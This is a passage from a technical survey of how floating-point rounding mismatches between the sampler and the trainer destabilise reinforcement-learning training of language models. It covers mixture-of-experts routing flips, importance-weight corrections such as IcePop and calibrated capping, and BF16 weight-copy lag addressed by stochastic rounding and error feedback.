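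By default, vLLM compiles its code and Hugging Face's trainer does not, so the usual set-up pairs compiled code with uncompiled code. This mismatch fits the finding that BF16 training collapsed only when vLLM's compiler optimisations were on, and it probably also explains part of the collapse that Qi and colleagues saw. FP16 would reduce the mismatch's effect because each extra rounding makes a smaller error.

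Compiling the trainer as well is the obvious remedy, but it delays the start of training, and responses of varying length can force recompilation. Ke and colleagues therefore looked for the operations that caused the problem.

### Aligning a single operation

In Qwen models, Ke and colleagues found three regions where fusion moves the rounding:

- the position encoding, together with a normalisation step that precedes it in some models;
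- SwiGLU, a multiplication in the feed-forward layers;
- the addition of each layer's output to the running representation, followed by normalisation.

They changed the uncompiled trainer to keep these regions' intermediate results in FP32, as the compiled sampler does, and to round each region's output to BF16. The matrix multiplications, attention kernels, sampler and loss stayed the same.

Before any training, they measured the effect on the KL divergence. For each model, they recomputed the same 512 responses with different regions aligned.

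| Model | KL divergence per token, ordinary BF16 (× 10⁻⁴) | Position encoding aligned | All three regions aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 (−22.1%) | 4.87 (−25.5%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 (−3.4%) | 6.77 (−9.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 (−8.9%) | 3.29 (−12.5%) |

They then trained these three models and Qwen3-4B-Base. Training with ordinary BF16 collapsed in all four. Aligning only the position encoding prevented every collapse, as did aligning all three regions or using a zero-mismatch reference. The result also held for the smallest model on a second mathematics dataset. Aligning the position encoding slowed the trainer's computation by 0.9% to 2.0%, compared with 5.3% to 10.9% for aligning all three regions.

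### Why average disagreement does not predict collapse

For Qwen3-1.7B, aligning the position encoding reduced the measured disagreement between sampler and trainer by only 3.4%. The log-probabilities they gave to a whole response differed by 3.80 on average before the change and by about 3.67 after it, equivalent to factors of 45 and 39 in probability. Despite this small reduction, one set-up collapsed and the other trained stably.

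The true reduction could be even smaller than the measured 0.25 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate averages positive and negative gaps over 2.6 million tokens, and the divergence implies a typical gap of about 0.039. If the tokens were independent, the standard error would be about 0.24 × 10⁻⁴, almost as large as the measured reduction. Recomputing the same responses cancels some of this noise, but probably not all. The noise may also explain why aligning SwiGLU alone appeared to increase the divergence in both Qwen3 models.

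Comparing models leads to the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed after starting at a divergence of 3.76 × 10⁻⁴, while Qwen3-1.7B with the aligned position encoding started at 7.19 × 10⁻⁴ and stayed stable. The models differ in other ways, but any upper limit on initial divergence that excluded the run that collapsed would also have excluded the stable one.

The initial average therefore does not predict collapse in these experiments. Divergence during training is more informative because it rose as the ordinary runs failed. However, that rise could be an effect of the failure as well as a cause.

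Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in different parts of the model affect the updates differently. Errors in the position encoding could act as bias instead of noise because the rotation angles repeat in every response, but the experiments do not test this.

To avoid such problems, engineers can specify more than the number format. Jiang describes an "execution contract" in IsoExec that also fixes details such as the kernel and the precision of running totals in both programs.

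### Where values fall between BF16 numbers

To look for structure in the errors, Ke and colleagues measured each intermediate value's rounding phase, its position between two neighbouring BF16 numbers:

$$\varphi(x)=\frac{x}{h(x)}-\left\lfloor\frac{x}{h(x)}\right\rfloor$$

Here $h(x)$ is the BF16 spacing at $x$. At a phase of 0, BF16 can store the value exactly. At a phase of 0.25, the value rounds down by a quarter of the spacing, and at 0.75 it rounds up by the same amount. If phases are spread evenly and do not depend on the spacing, the errors average to zero.

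Ke and colleagues used a Fourier statistic to measure how unevenly the phases were spread. The statistic is 0 for an even spread and 1 if every value has the same phase. Its typical value was below 0.001 for the outputs of matrix multiplications, attention and normalisation, about 0.04 for the intermediate results in SwiGLU, 0.05 to 0.19 for the products in the position encoding, and 0.44 to 0.47 for the sums of layer outputs.

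The value for sums is high because of how BF16 numbers are spaced. Between 2 and 4 they are multiples of 1/64, and the sum of two such numbers lies between 4 and 8, where the spacing is 1/32. The sum is therefore either exactly storable or exactly halfway between two storable numbers, so its phase is 0 or 0.5.

The analysis shows that values in the three regions differ from most others in the model, but it only partly explains the training result. An uneven spread of phases need not cause bias. Rounding errors at phases 0.25 and 0.75 cancel when the two are equally common, and values that all have phase 0 score the maximum of 1 with no rounding error. The sums of layer outputs also score much higher than the position encoding, so the statistic does not single out the position encoding. Ke and colleagues did not train models with only one of the other two regions aligned, so aligning either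 one might also have prevented collapse.

### A small error that always has the same sign

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the full causal chain from uneven rounding to failed training. They studied a fault that users had reported for more than two years, in which the loss exploded after several thousand steps when GPT-2, an early language model, was trained to predict text using BF16 and flash attention, a fast attention algorithm.

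Qiu and Yao recorded the order of the training data in a failing run and reused that order in every experiment. They found that flash attention in the second of the 12 layers was enough to cause the failure. Computing attention's output in FP32 prevented the failure, even with everything else in BF16.

Attention adds up numbers from earlier tokens, each multiplied by a weight. To avoid overflow, the software scales the weights so that the largest is exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the largest weight, both weights are 1, and the sum includes two unscaled BF16 numbers. Those two numbers can add up to a value exactly halfway between two adjacent BF16 numbers.

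In one example, the two large terms add up to −4.703125, which is halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875. An exact tie would round up in some cases and down in others, but most of the numbers being added were negative, so the small remaining terms moved the total just past the halfway point, to −4.70399. BF16 stores this as −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. The same thing happened across many tokens, with an error of the same sign.

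The error then entered the gradient. The backward pass multiplies attention's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. In the affected dimensions, both the error and this gradient were usually negative, so their product was positive. Qiu and Yao show that the resulting error in the gradient of one weight matrix is approximately

$$\Delta G\approx\alpha\Big(\sum_{T} e_T\Big)\,M$$

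where $e_T$ is the error from token $T$, $\alpha$ is a constant and $M$ is a matrix that stayed similar across tokens and training steps. In the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao tracked before the failure, the running total of these errors was consistently positive. Every update therefore pushed the weights in a similar direction, until the weights and the numbers computed from them became too large.

To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the scaling so that tied weights are always below 1. The change does not affect the result in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it prevented the explosion over 600,000 steps with two different optimisers, and over 100,000 steps in a larger GPT-2 model.

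This was ordinary training on fixed text, with no sampler, rewards or feedback from the policy's own responses. It shows that rounding errors of normal size can ruin training if they share a sign and a direction, but not that the same bias caused the collapses in reinforcement learning. There, matching the rounding was enough to restore stability, even though the rounding remained.

### Training in 8 bits

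The most common 8-bit format, a version of FP8, has only 4 significant binary digits, so its numbers are 16 times as far apart as in BF16. Work in 2026 found that using it in both the sampler and the trainer was often safer than using it only in the sampler. In *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), an FP8 sampler with a BF16 trainer worked for responses of up to 4,000 tokens, but training collapsed within about 20 steps at 16,000. With matching FP8 arithmetic in both programs, average scores stayed within 3 points of BF16. In *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter dense model trained with an FP8 sampler, a BF16 trainer and importance weights stayed close to BF16 results. A larger mixture-of-experts model crashed near step 700 with the same setup but remained stable with FP8 in both programs. Gradients needed a second 8-bit format with a wider range, since training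 without it collapsed after about 500 steps. LMSYS (2026) matched the two programs more closely by making them convert numbers to 8 bits in exactly the same way.

Matching the formats does not remove every problem. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used FP8 in both programs, and their models began to produce garbled text after about 100 steps. The trainer used FP8 for both probabilities in the ratio, but their errors did not cancel. The ratio's relative error was 1.7 to 2.9 times that of a single probability. This noise pushed the ratios of many tokens with negative advantages below the lower clipping limit, so garbled responses often went unpenalized. Average scores for an 8-billion-parameter model fell by 3.5 to 11.5 points. Chen and colleagues then recomputed the ratios in BF16 every 20 steps and adjusted the FP8 clipping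 limits to match. With this correction, scores ranged from 1.7 points below the BF16 result to 1.0 point above it.

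## Mixture-of-experts models: rounding that selects different parts of the network

In the *FP8-RL* experiments, a set-up that worked for a dense model crashed a larger mixture-of-experts model near step 700. Size may explain part of the difference, but rounding can also change which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process a token, which cannot happen in a dense model.

### How a rounding error changes the route

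A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. A router scores each expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the $K$ highest-scoring experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer, so each token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues write the Qwen3 version of the layer as

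$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $s_i$ is its score and $S$ is the set of $K$ selected experts. The gate $g_i$ is the expert's share of the output.

Suppose a layer runs the two highest-scoring experts for each token. Expert A has a score of 3, while B and C have exact scores of 2.009 and 2.007. The gap of 0.002 between B and C is much smaller than the BF16 spacing at that size, 0.0156. The sampler computes both scores accurately before rounding them, but the trainer adds in a different order and makes errors of −0.0015 for B and +0.001 for C.

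| | Score of B | Score of C | Experts selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler, before rounding | 2.0090 | 2.0070 | |
| Sampler, in BF16 | 2.0156 | 2.0000 | A and B |
| Trainer, before rounding | 2.0075 | 2.0080 | |
| Trainer, in BF16 | 2.0000 | 2.0156 | A and C |

Suppose experts A, B and C return 1, 2 and −1 for one of the numbers that represent the token. The second expert's gate is 0.272 in both programs, so the sampler, which uses A and B, gets 0.728 × 1 + 0.272 × 2 = 1.27, while the trainer, which uses A and C, gets 0.728 × 1 − 0.272 × 1 = 0.46. Errors of about 0.001 in the scores have changed the output by 0.82.

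The size of this jump depends on how much the two experts differ, not on the size of the rounding error. A finer number format therefore makes flips rarer but not smaller. The expert at the cutoff has the smallest gate of those selected, so with eight selected experts a single flip replaces at most an eighth of the mixture. But the next layer receives a different input and may select different experts too.

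### How often the routes differ

Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron and compared the selected experts. About 10% of router decisions differed. The selection differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers for the average token. If the differences were independent, a 10% rate over 48 layers would affect 99.4% of tokens. The observed 94% is lower, which suggests that differences cluster in certain tokens, as they would if one difference caused others.

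The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model, compared with 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. The mixture-of-experts model also had about ten times as many tokens for which the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two.

### Replaying the sampler's choices

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the sampler selected for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes the gates from its own scores:

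$$g_i^{\text{replay}}=\frac{e^{s_i^{\text{trainer}}}}{\sum_{j\in S^{\text{sampler}}}e^{s_j^{\text{trainer}}}}$$

The router therefore still receives a gradient, and the update reaches the experts used to generate the response. In the example above, the trainer would use A and B and get 1.269, compared with the sampler's 1.272.

Replay reduced the KL divergence in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level. Since replay changes only the routes, this is good evidence that routing causes most of the extra disagreement in mixture-of-experts models.

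Ma and colleagues then trained the model on mathematics problems for up to 180 steps. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with replay | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with truncated importance weights | 66.2 | Step 105 |
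| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with truncated importance weights | 69.2 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |

Ma and colleagues evaluated each run every five steps and reported its highest score. This favours runs that lasted longer, so the collapses are stronger evidence than small differences in score. Replay also prevented a collapse on software engineering tasks and in a smaller DeepSeek model. It made each training step about 3% longer. Adding truncated importance weights to replay did not help, and in the fine-tuned model it lowered the score by 1.7 points.

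Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, using a model fine-tuned from the same base. Their sampler used FP8 and their trainer BF16. With one update per batch, replay reduced the KL divergence but did not improve the scores. Without importance weights, training soon collapsed whether or not they used replay.

They suggest that the results may conflict because Ma and colleagues trained for only 180 steps, or because their BF16 sampler was a milder test. The second reason explains more, because run length cannot explain why replay failed to prevent an early collapse. An FP8 sampler disagrees with a BF16 trainer even when both use the same experts.

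Replay did help Zheng and colleagues when they made several updates from each batch. The trainer's routes would otherwise change as its weights changed, and replay holds them fixed. With two updates per batch, replaying the routes the trainer had chosen before the first update worked best. With four or eight, replaying the sampler's routes worked better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replay also has a drawback, since the trainer optimises a model with imposed routes instead of the routes its own router would select.

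### The exact importance weight

Importance weights leave the disagreement in place and change how much each token counts. For a sampled token, let $p$ be the trainer's probability, $q$ the sampler's and $k=p/q$ the importance weight. If $f(a)$ is any quantity that depends on the token $a$, such as its contribution to the gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)]=\sum_a\pi(a)f(a)=\sum_a\mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,f(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[k(a)f(a)]$$

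where $\pi$ is the trainer's policy and $\mu$ the sampler's. Weighting each of the sampler's tokens by $k$ therefore gives the average that the trainer's own tokens would have given. This requires that the sampler can produce every token that the trainer can.

The average is correct, but the variance can be very large:

$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu(k)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}-1$$

Suppose that after a routing flip, the trainer gives one token a probability of 0.1 and the sampler gives it 0.0001. Its importance weight is 1,000, and it contributes 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 to the expected squared weight. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, they contribute only 0.81 together, so nearly all the variance comes from a token that the sampler draws about once in 10,000 times. In batches of 1,000 draws, about 90% would not contain the token, and their average weight would be 0.9. A batch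 that contained it once would have an average weight of 1.9. These errors cancel over many batches, but each update uses only one batch.

The exact weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' weights. Li and Liu (2025) show that using this product removes the bias completely, but its variance can grow exponentially with response length. If the tokens' weights are independent and each has a variance of 0.002, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.001, the average squared weight is 1.002¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4 for 1,000 tokens and about 480 million for 10,000.

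Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch*, documentation for a training library, measures the resulting loss of information with the effective sample size. For weights that average 1, this measure is one divided by the average squared weight. With an average squared weight of 7.4, 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 136 equally weighted ones.

Many trainers therefore weight each token only by its own $k$, leaving the earlier tokens uncorrected. Zheng and colleagues show that the resulting gradient equals the exact one when the two policies are identical and approximates it well when they are close.

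### Truncating, masking and rejecting

Truncating the importance weights at 2, as in the VeXact tests, gives the token in the example a weight of 2 instead of 1,000. This adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. Yao and colleagues used truncated importance weights to improve the training of a dense Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

Yao, Liu and colleagues presented later results in a talk, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026). Generating responses took about 70% of the training time for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they tried a faster 8-bit sampler. With truncated weights, it matched a BF16 sampler that used the same correction and outperformed an uncorrected BF16 sampler. In a smaller model, uncapped weights amplified gradient noise and made training unstable. Truncation did not always help where the disagreement was already small, but it did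 no harm.

Truncation does not always prevent collapse. It delayed the collapse of Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned model from step 60 to step 105, and Qi and colleagues also saw BF16 runs collapse even with truncation.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group, argue that truncated weights can reach a plateau because extreme tokens still contribute to the gradient. Their method, IcePop, discards such tokens:

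$$k_{\text{IcePop}}=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } \alpha\le k\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the common limits of 0.5 and 5, IcePop ignores a token with a weight of 1,000, whereas truncation would give it a weight of 2. The methods differ less for small weights, because a token with a weight of 0.01 has almost no influence even under truncation. Zhao and colleagues report that IcePop gave stable training and better test results on a mixture-of-experts model.

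*INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, describes using the same limits. The model's developers also discarded any response containing a token with a weight below 0.00001. They found that an unaddressed mismatch could crash a run several days after it started.

Fixed limits on the weight allow smaller absolute differences in probability for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 1% and the sampler gives it 0.15%, the weight is 6.7 and IcePop discards the token, although the probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. If the trainer gives 50% and the sampler 90%, the weight is 0.56 and IcePop keeps the token, although the difference is 40 percentage points.

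Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), also at Ant Group, found that IcePop masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the two programs was widening. Their replacement, KPop, treats each prediction as a choice between the sampled token and all other tokens combined. It discards the sampled token if the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities for that choice is too large. In the examples above, the divergence is about 0.01 for the first token and 0.51 for the second, so KPop keeps the first and discards the second, the opposite of IcePop's decisions.

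Sequence-level rejection discards whole responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, adopted it after four GRPO runs failed while training a dense 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason with tools. The gradients suddenly exploded, and the usual remedies did not help. Their method multiplies the token weights in a response and drops the response if the product exceeds a limit. Capping the product would still let a response with an extreme weight influence the update.

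According to *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a blog post that summarises this work, rejection did better than capping and exceeded the best reward reached before the collapse. A later version uses the geometric mean of the token weights, which does not automatically shrink or grow with the number of tokens. For example, if 5,000 tokens each have a weight of 0.999, the product of the weights is 0.007 but their geometric mean is 0.999.

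### Separating disagreement from confidence

Yu and colleagues looked for a measure of disagreement that does not depend on how probable the token is. They used log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

It follows that $(1-q)/q=e^{d}(1-p)/p$. Since $1/q=1+(1-q)/q$, multiplying by $p$ gives

$$k=\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{d}$$

The same disagreement therefore changes the importance weight much more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. If $d=1$, the weight is 2.55 for a token with a trainer probability of 10% and 1.02 for one with a trainer probability of 99%. In measurements on a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $d$ varied by a factor of only 1.8 between confident and uncertain tokens, but that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000.

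The rare, very large differences in raw scores carry over to $d$, giving it many more extreme values than a normal distribution would have. The largest disagreement was 19.4, compared with 2.1 in a dense Qwen model. To measure the link with routing, Yu and colleagues counted the layers in which the sampler and the trainer selected different experts, and measured how much the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens changed.

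| Model and routing at the current token | Share of log-probabilities that differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.003% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in all 24 layers | 4.5% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in 7 or more layers | 18.5% |

The association is strong but observational, and routing at the current token does not account for the whole difference. Routing flips at earlier tokens may explain some of the rest, because attention carries their effects forward. Only 0.25% of tokens came after text that the two programs had routed identically.

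A few of these tokens can dominate an update. In a trained model, tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of $k$. The average of $(k-p)^2$ over about 511,000 tokens was 22.9, and one token with a weight of about 3,400 could alone produce that average.

Yu and colleagues therefore limit $e^{d}$ to $1+\lambda$, which is the same as capping the importance weight at

$$k\le 1+\lambda(1-p)$$

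They call this calibrated importance sampling. With their default $\lambda$ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 10%, 2.15 at 50% and 1.02 at 99%. The cap falls as the probability rises because a weight well above 1 indicates a much larger disagreement when the token is likely.

They compared the methods on three mixture-of-experts models, training each on GSM8K with three random seeds and averaging accuracy over five mathematics tests.

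| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token weight | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncated token weight | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Sequence-level rejection | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

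The calibrated cap came first on all three models, but it led IcePop by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and three seeds are too few to establish a difference that small with confidence. The exact weight did better than no correction on two of the three models, despite its large variance.

### When the cap is finer than the stored numbers

For very confident tokens, the calibrated cap is so close to 1 that rounding error alone can raise a token's weight above it, even if the two programs agree. At a probability of 99.9%, the cap is 1.0023, but storing the log-probabilities can change the weight by about 0.005.

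Yu and colleagues prevent this by replacing $1-p$ in the formula with 0.005 whenever $1-p$ is below 0.005, so the cap never falls below 1.0115. Without this floor, the smallest model's average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 29.02, below the result with no correction and about the same as before training. A floor of 0.02 worked almost as well as 0.005, but a floor of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 32.17, because the cap was then the same for all tokens with $p$ above 0.9.

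The damage is surprisingly large, given that each truncation in this range removes less than 1% of a token's weight. This is probably because the cap turns noise into bias. Rounding makes some weights slightly too high and others slightly too low, but an upper cap removes only the positive errors, so the average weight of very confident tokens falls below its proper value in every batch. A related test with $\lambda=0$ is consistent with this explanation. That setting makes the cap 1 for every token, which cuts all the positive errors, and accuracy fell to 8.75.

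### The trained policy and the deployed policy

Even a perfect importance weight corrects only the gradient estimate. In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, the objective is the expected reward of responses drawn from the trainer's policy, $\pi$. Users receive responses from an inference engine, which is usually the same kind of software as the sampler, whose policy is $\mu$. Reweighting therefore optimizes the model for the trainer's arithmetic, even though the deployed model will usually run with arithmetic like the sampler's.

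Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it continues with token A and 0 if it continues with token B. The trainer uses one expert and gives A a probability of 90%, while the sampler uses another and gives it 60%. With exact importance weights, the estimated expected reward is 0.9, but users get 0.6. The gradient is also too small, because a small increase in A's score raises the expected reward in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. This is 0.09 for the trainer and 0.24 for the sampler. As the trainer's probability for A approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, even if the deployed model still often chooses B.

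A small average divergence does not guarantee a small loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)}$$

where the divergence is between whole responses and equals the sum over their tokens. At 0.001 per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 1, so the expected rewards could differ by as much as 0.71. Actual differences are usually far smaller, as with the untrained model that Qi and colleagues tested in three number formats.

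Reweighting also doesn't stop the mismatch from growing, as Guo and colleagues saw with IcePop. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and that smaller updates can limit it. They criticise masking and clipping for suppressing extreme samples without addressing this cause.

Routing replay partly closes the gap, because the trainer optimises the model with the experts that the sampler used. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a bias because they aim to optimise the trainer's own policy. For a model that will run on the sampler's software, the replayed routes may be the better target, at least until further updates change which experts the sampler selects. Bit-identical kernels remove the gap during training and FP16 narrows it, but the gap can reopen if a company later serves the model in another number format or with different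 kernels.

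## Weight updates lost in the copy sent to the sampler

The optimiser updates the FP32 master weights, but the sampler receives a copy rounded to the nearest BF16 values, and most updates are too small to change that copy. The sampler and the trainer can therefore agree exactly on every token while both use weights that barely reflect recent training. Gao and Gao measured how this rounding affects learning and tested another way to make the copy.

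### Why most updates vanish

A typical weight in a language model is about 0.02 in magnitude, where BF16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. Training usually starts from a BF16 model, so each weight starts at an exact BF16 value and has to move by half the spacing, about 0.00006, before the BF16 copy changes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam moves the weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ per step, so the first change takes about 61 steps even if every update has the same sign.

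If the signs were random, the typical distance after $n$ steps would be $\sqrt{n}\times10^{-6}$, so the weight would need about 3,700 steps. Rounding therefore suppresses back-and-forth movement much more strongly than steady movement.

Hugging Face had already derived a threshold of $|w|/256$ for a weight $w$. This is an upper limit, since half the spacing between adjacent representable values lies between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$.

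Gao and Gao found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights in the sampler's copy of Qwen3-1.7B changed per step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of BF16 weights stayed the same at each step in five models, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.5% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's FP32 master weights changed between two transfers to the sampler, but only 2.4% of the weights changed in FP16, 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in FP8.

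These two groups and Hugging Face used the effect to save bandwidth. A trainer can send only the weights that changed, and the sampler can rebuild the full copy exactly. In Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), this reduced each transfer for a small model from 1.2 GB to 20–35 MB, "with zero approximation". That phrase applies only to the transfer, since rounding has already removed most of the updates by then.

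Gao and Gao estimate that the sampler lags the optimiser by 50 to 150 steps. The lag depends on the size of the weight, as the copy of a very small weight changes almost at once, while the copy of a large one may never change during a run. A copy can also overshoot. In the example, after 62 steps in one direction, the master weight has moved by 0.000062, but its copy has jumped by 0.000122. The lag is therefore most consistent early in training, when most copied weights have yet to make their first jump.

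On 64 knights-and-knaves problems (logic puzzles about who is lying), accuracy with an FP32 sampler rose from 0.17 to 0.84 after one optimiser step. When the sampler used the rounded BF16 copy, accuracy was still 0.19 after three steps. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, and together these tiny changes can have a large effect.

### Why the usual check misses the lag

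Training software normally compares the trainer's probability for a token with the sampler's. When the trainer computes in BF16, it rounds the master weights in the same way as the copy, so both programs use the same rounded weights. Gao and Gao distinguish this visible ratio from a hidden one:

$$\rho_{\text{visible}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y)},\qquad \rho_{\text{hidden}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{master}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{copy}}(y)}$$

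Here $\pi_{\text{master}}$ is the policy with the unrounded FP32 weights, and $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ is the policy with the weights the sampler received. The visible ratio stays near 1 no matter how far the master weights have moved.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the average absolute log of the visible ratio stayed near 0.01 per token throughout training, a difference of about 1% in probability. The same average for the hidden ratio grew from almost zero to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics problems and to about 0.45, a factor of about 1.6, on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Truncated importance weights cannot correct this gap because they use the visible ratio. Bit-identical kernels do not remove it either.

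The trainer in Hugging Face's failed run was an exception because it computed directly with the FP32 master weights. The precision gap in its ratio therefore included the difference between the master weights and the copy sent to the sampler, which may partly explain why the gap grew during that run.

The sampler draws responses from the copy and the trainer computes the gradient at the copy, so the gradient is correct for that policy. The hidden ratio is therefore not a missing importance weight. The problem is that the optimiser applies the update to the master weights, and the copy may not change for many steps.

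### Rounding that preserves small updates on average

Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two storable numbers on either side of a value. If the value lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the lower number to the upper one, it rounds up with probability $p$. According to *Stochastic rounding* (Croci, Fasi and colleagues, 2022), the idea dates from the 1950s and prevents long series of tiny updates from having no effect.

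After ten upward steps, the weight in the earlier example is 0.00001 above its starting point, or 8.2% of the way to the next BF16 number. Rounding to the nearest number would erase this movement. With stochastic rounding, about 82 of 1,000 such weights would move up by the full 0.000122, so the average movement would still be 0.00001.

Error feedback achieves a similar result without random numbers. It stores the rounding error from each copy and adds it to the master weight before rounding the next copy. The table shows a master weight that stays 0.4 BF16 spacings above a storable number.

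| Copy | Master weight plus stored error | Rounded value | New stored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The five rounded values average exactly 0.4, whereas ordinary rounding would give 0 every time.

Both methods can make a larger error in a single weight than rounding to the nearest number would, but their errors average to zero, across random draws or over time. The policy itself is still not exactly unbiased, because its probabilities are a nonlinear function of the weights.

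For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a full copy took 4.3 milliseconds with ordinary rounding, 22 with stochastic rounding and 37 with error feedback. A training step took at least 31 seconds, so the extra time hardly matters. Error feedback also needs 6.9 GB of memory to store the errors. Since 2% to 15% of the copied weights now change at each step, a transfer of only the changes is 5 to 30 times larger than with ordinary rounding, though still much smaller than the full model.

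### Why the trainer must use the same copy

With either method, the sampler's copy no longer matches the weights the trainer gets by rounding the master weights to the nearest representable value. If the trainer keeps using its own rounded weights, the difference adds noise to the probability ratio and can trigger clipping.

Gao and Gao therefore compute the loss with the same rounded copy of the weights that generated the responses. They apply the resulting gradient to the master weights as if no rounding had taken place, an approximation called a straight-through estimator. They call the combination of unbiased rounding and a shared copy Fair Cast. *InterQ-RL* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for 8-bit samplers, in which the trainer simulates 8-bit arithmetic but keeps high-precision master weights.

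Changing only the rounding made results worse. With error feedback but no shared copy, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. With stochastic rounding, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61% to 13% within 19 steps, and the model began repeating itself. The share of clipped tokens rose with the share of weights that changed in each copy. Eventually every response in every group was wrong, so there was no gradient.

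Nazemi and colleagues also found that stochastic rounding in the sampler alone was not enough, because the reward levelled off well below the FP16 result. But in their experiments the trainer and sampler did not need the same random draw, since drawing new rounded weights for every forward pass worked as well as sharing one copy. The two studies agree that the trainer needs unbiased rounding too, but disagree on whether its weights must match the sampler's exactly.

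### The paired runs

Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with ordinary rounding in 25 pairs of runs, using models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and the optimisers AdamW and Muon. Most runs lasted 150 steps. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point of ordinary rounding in six, and behind in one. Its average gain was 6.1 points.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy with ordinary rounding | Accuracy with Fair Cast |
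|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 1.7B | 33% | 57% |
| Knights-and-knaves | 0.6B | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Knights-and-knaves, Muon | 1.7B | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| GSM8K | 0.6B | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| MATH, levels 3–5 | 0.6B | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| MATH, levels 3–5 | 1.7B | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| MBPP+, a programming test | 1.7B | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| Nim, a game | 1.7B | 57.0% | 58.0% |
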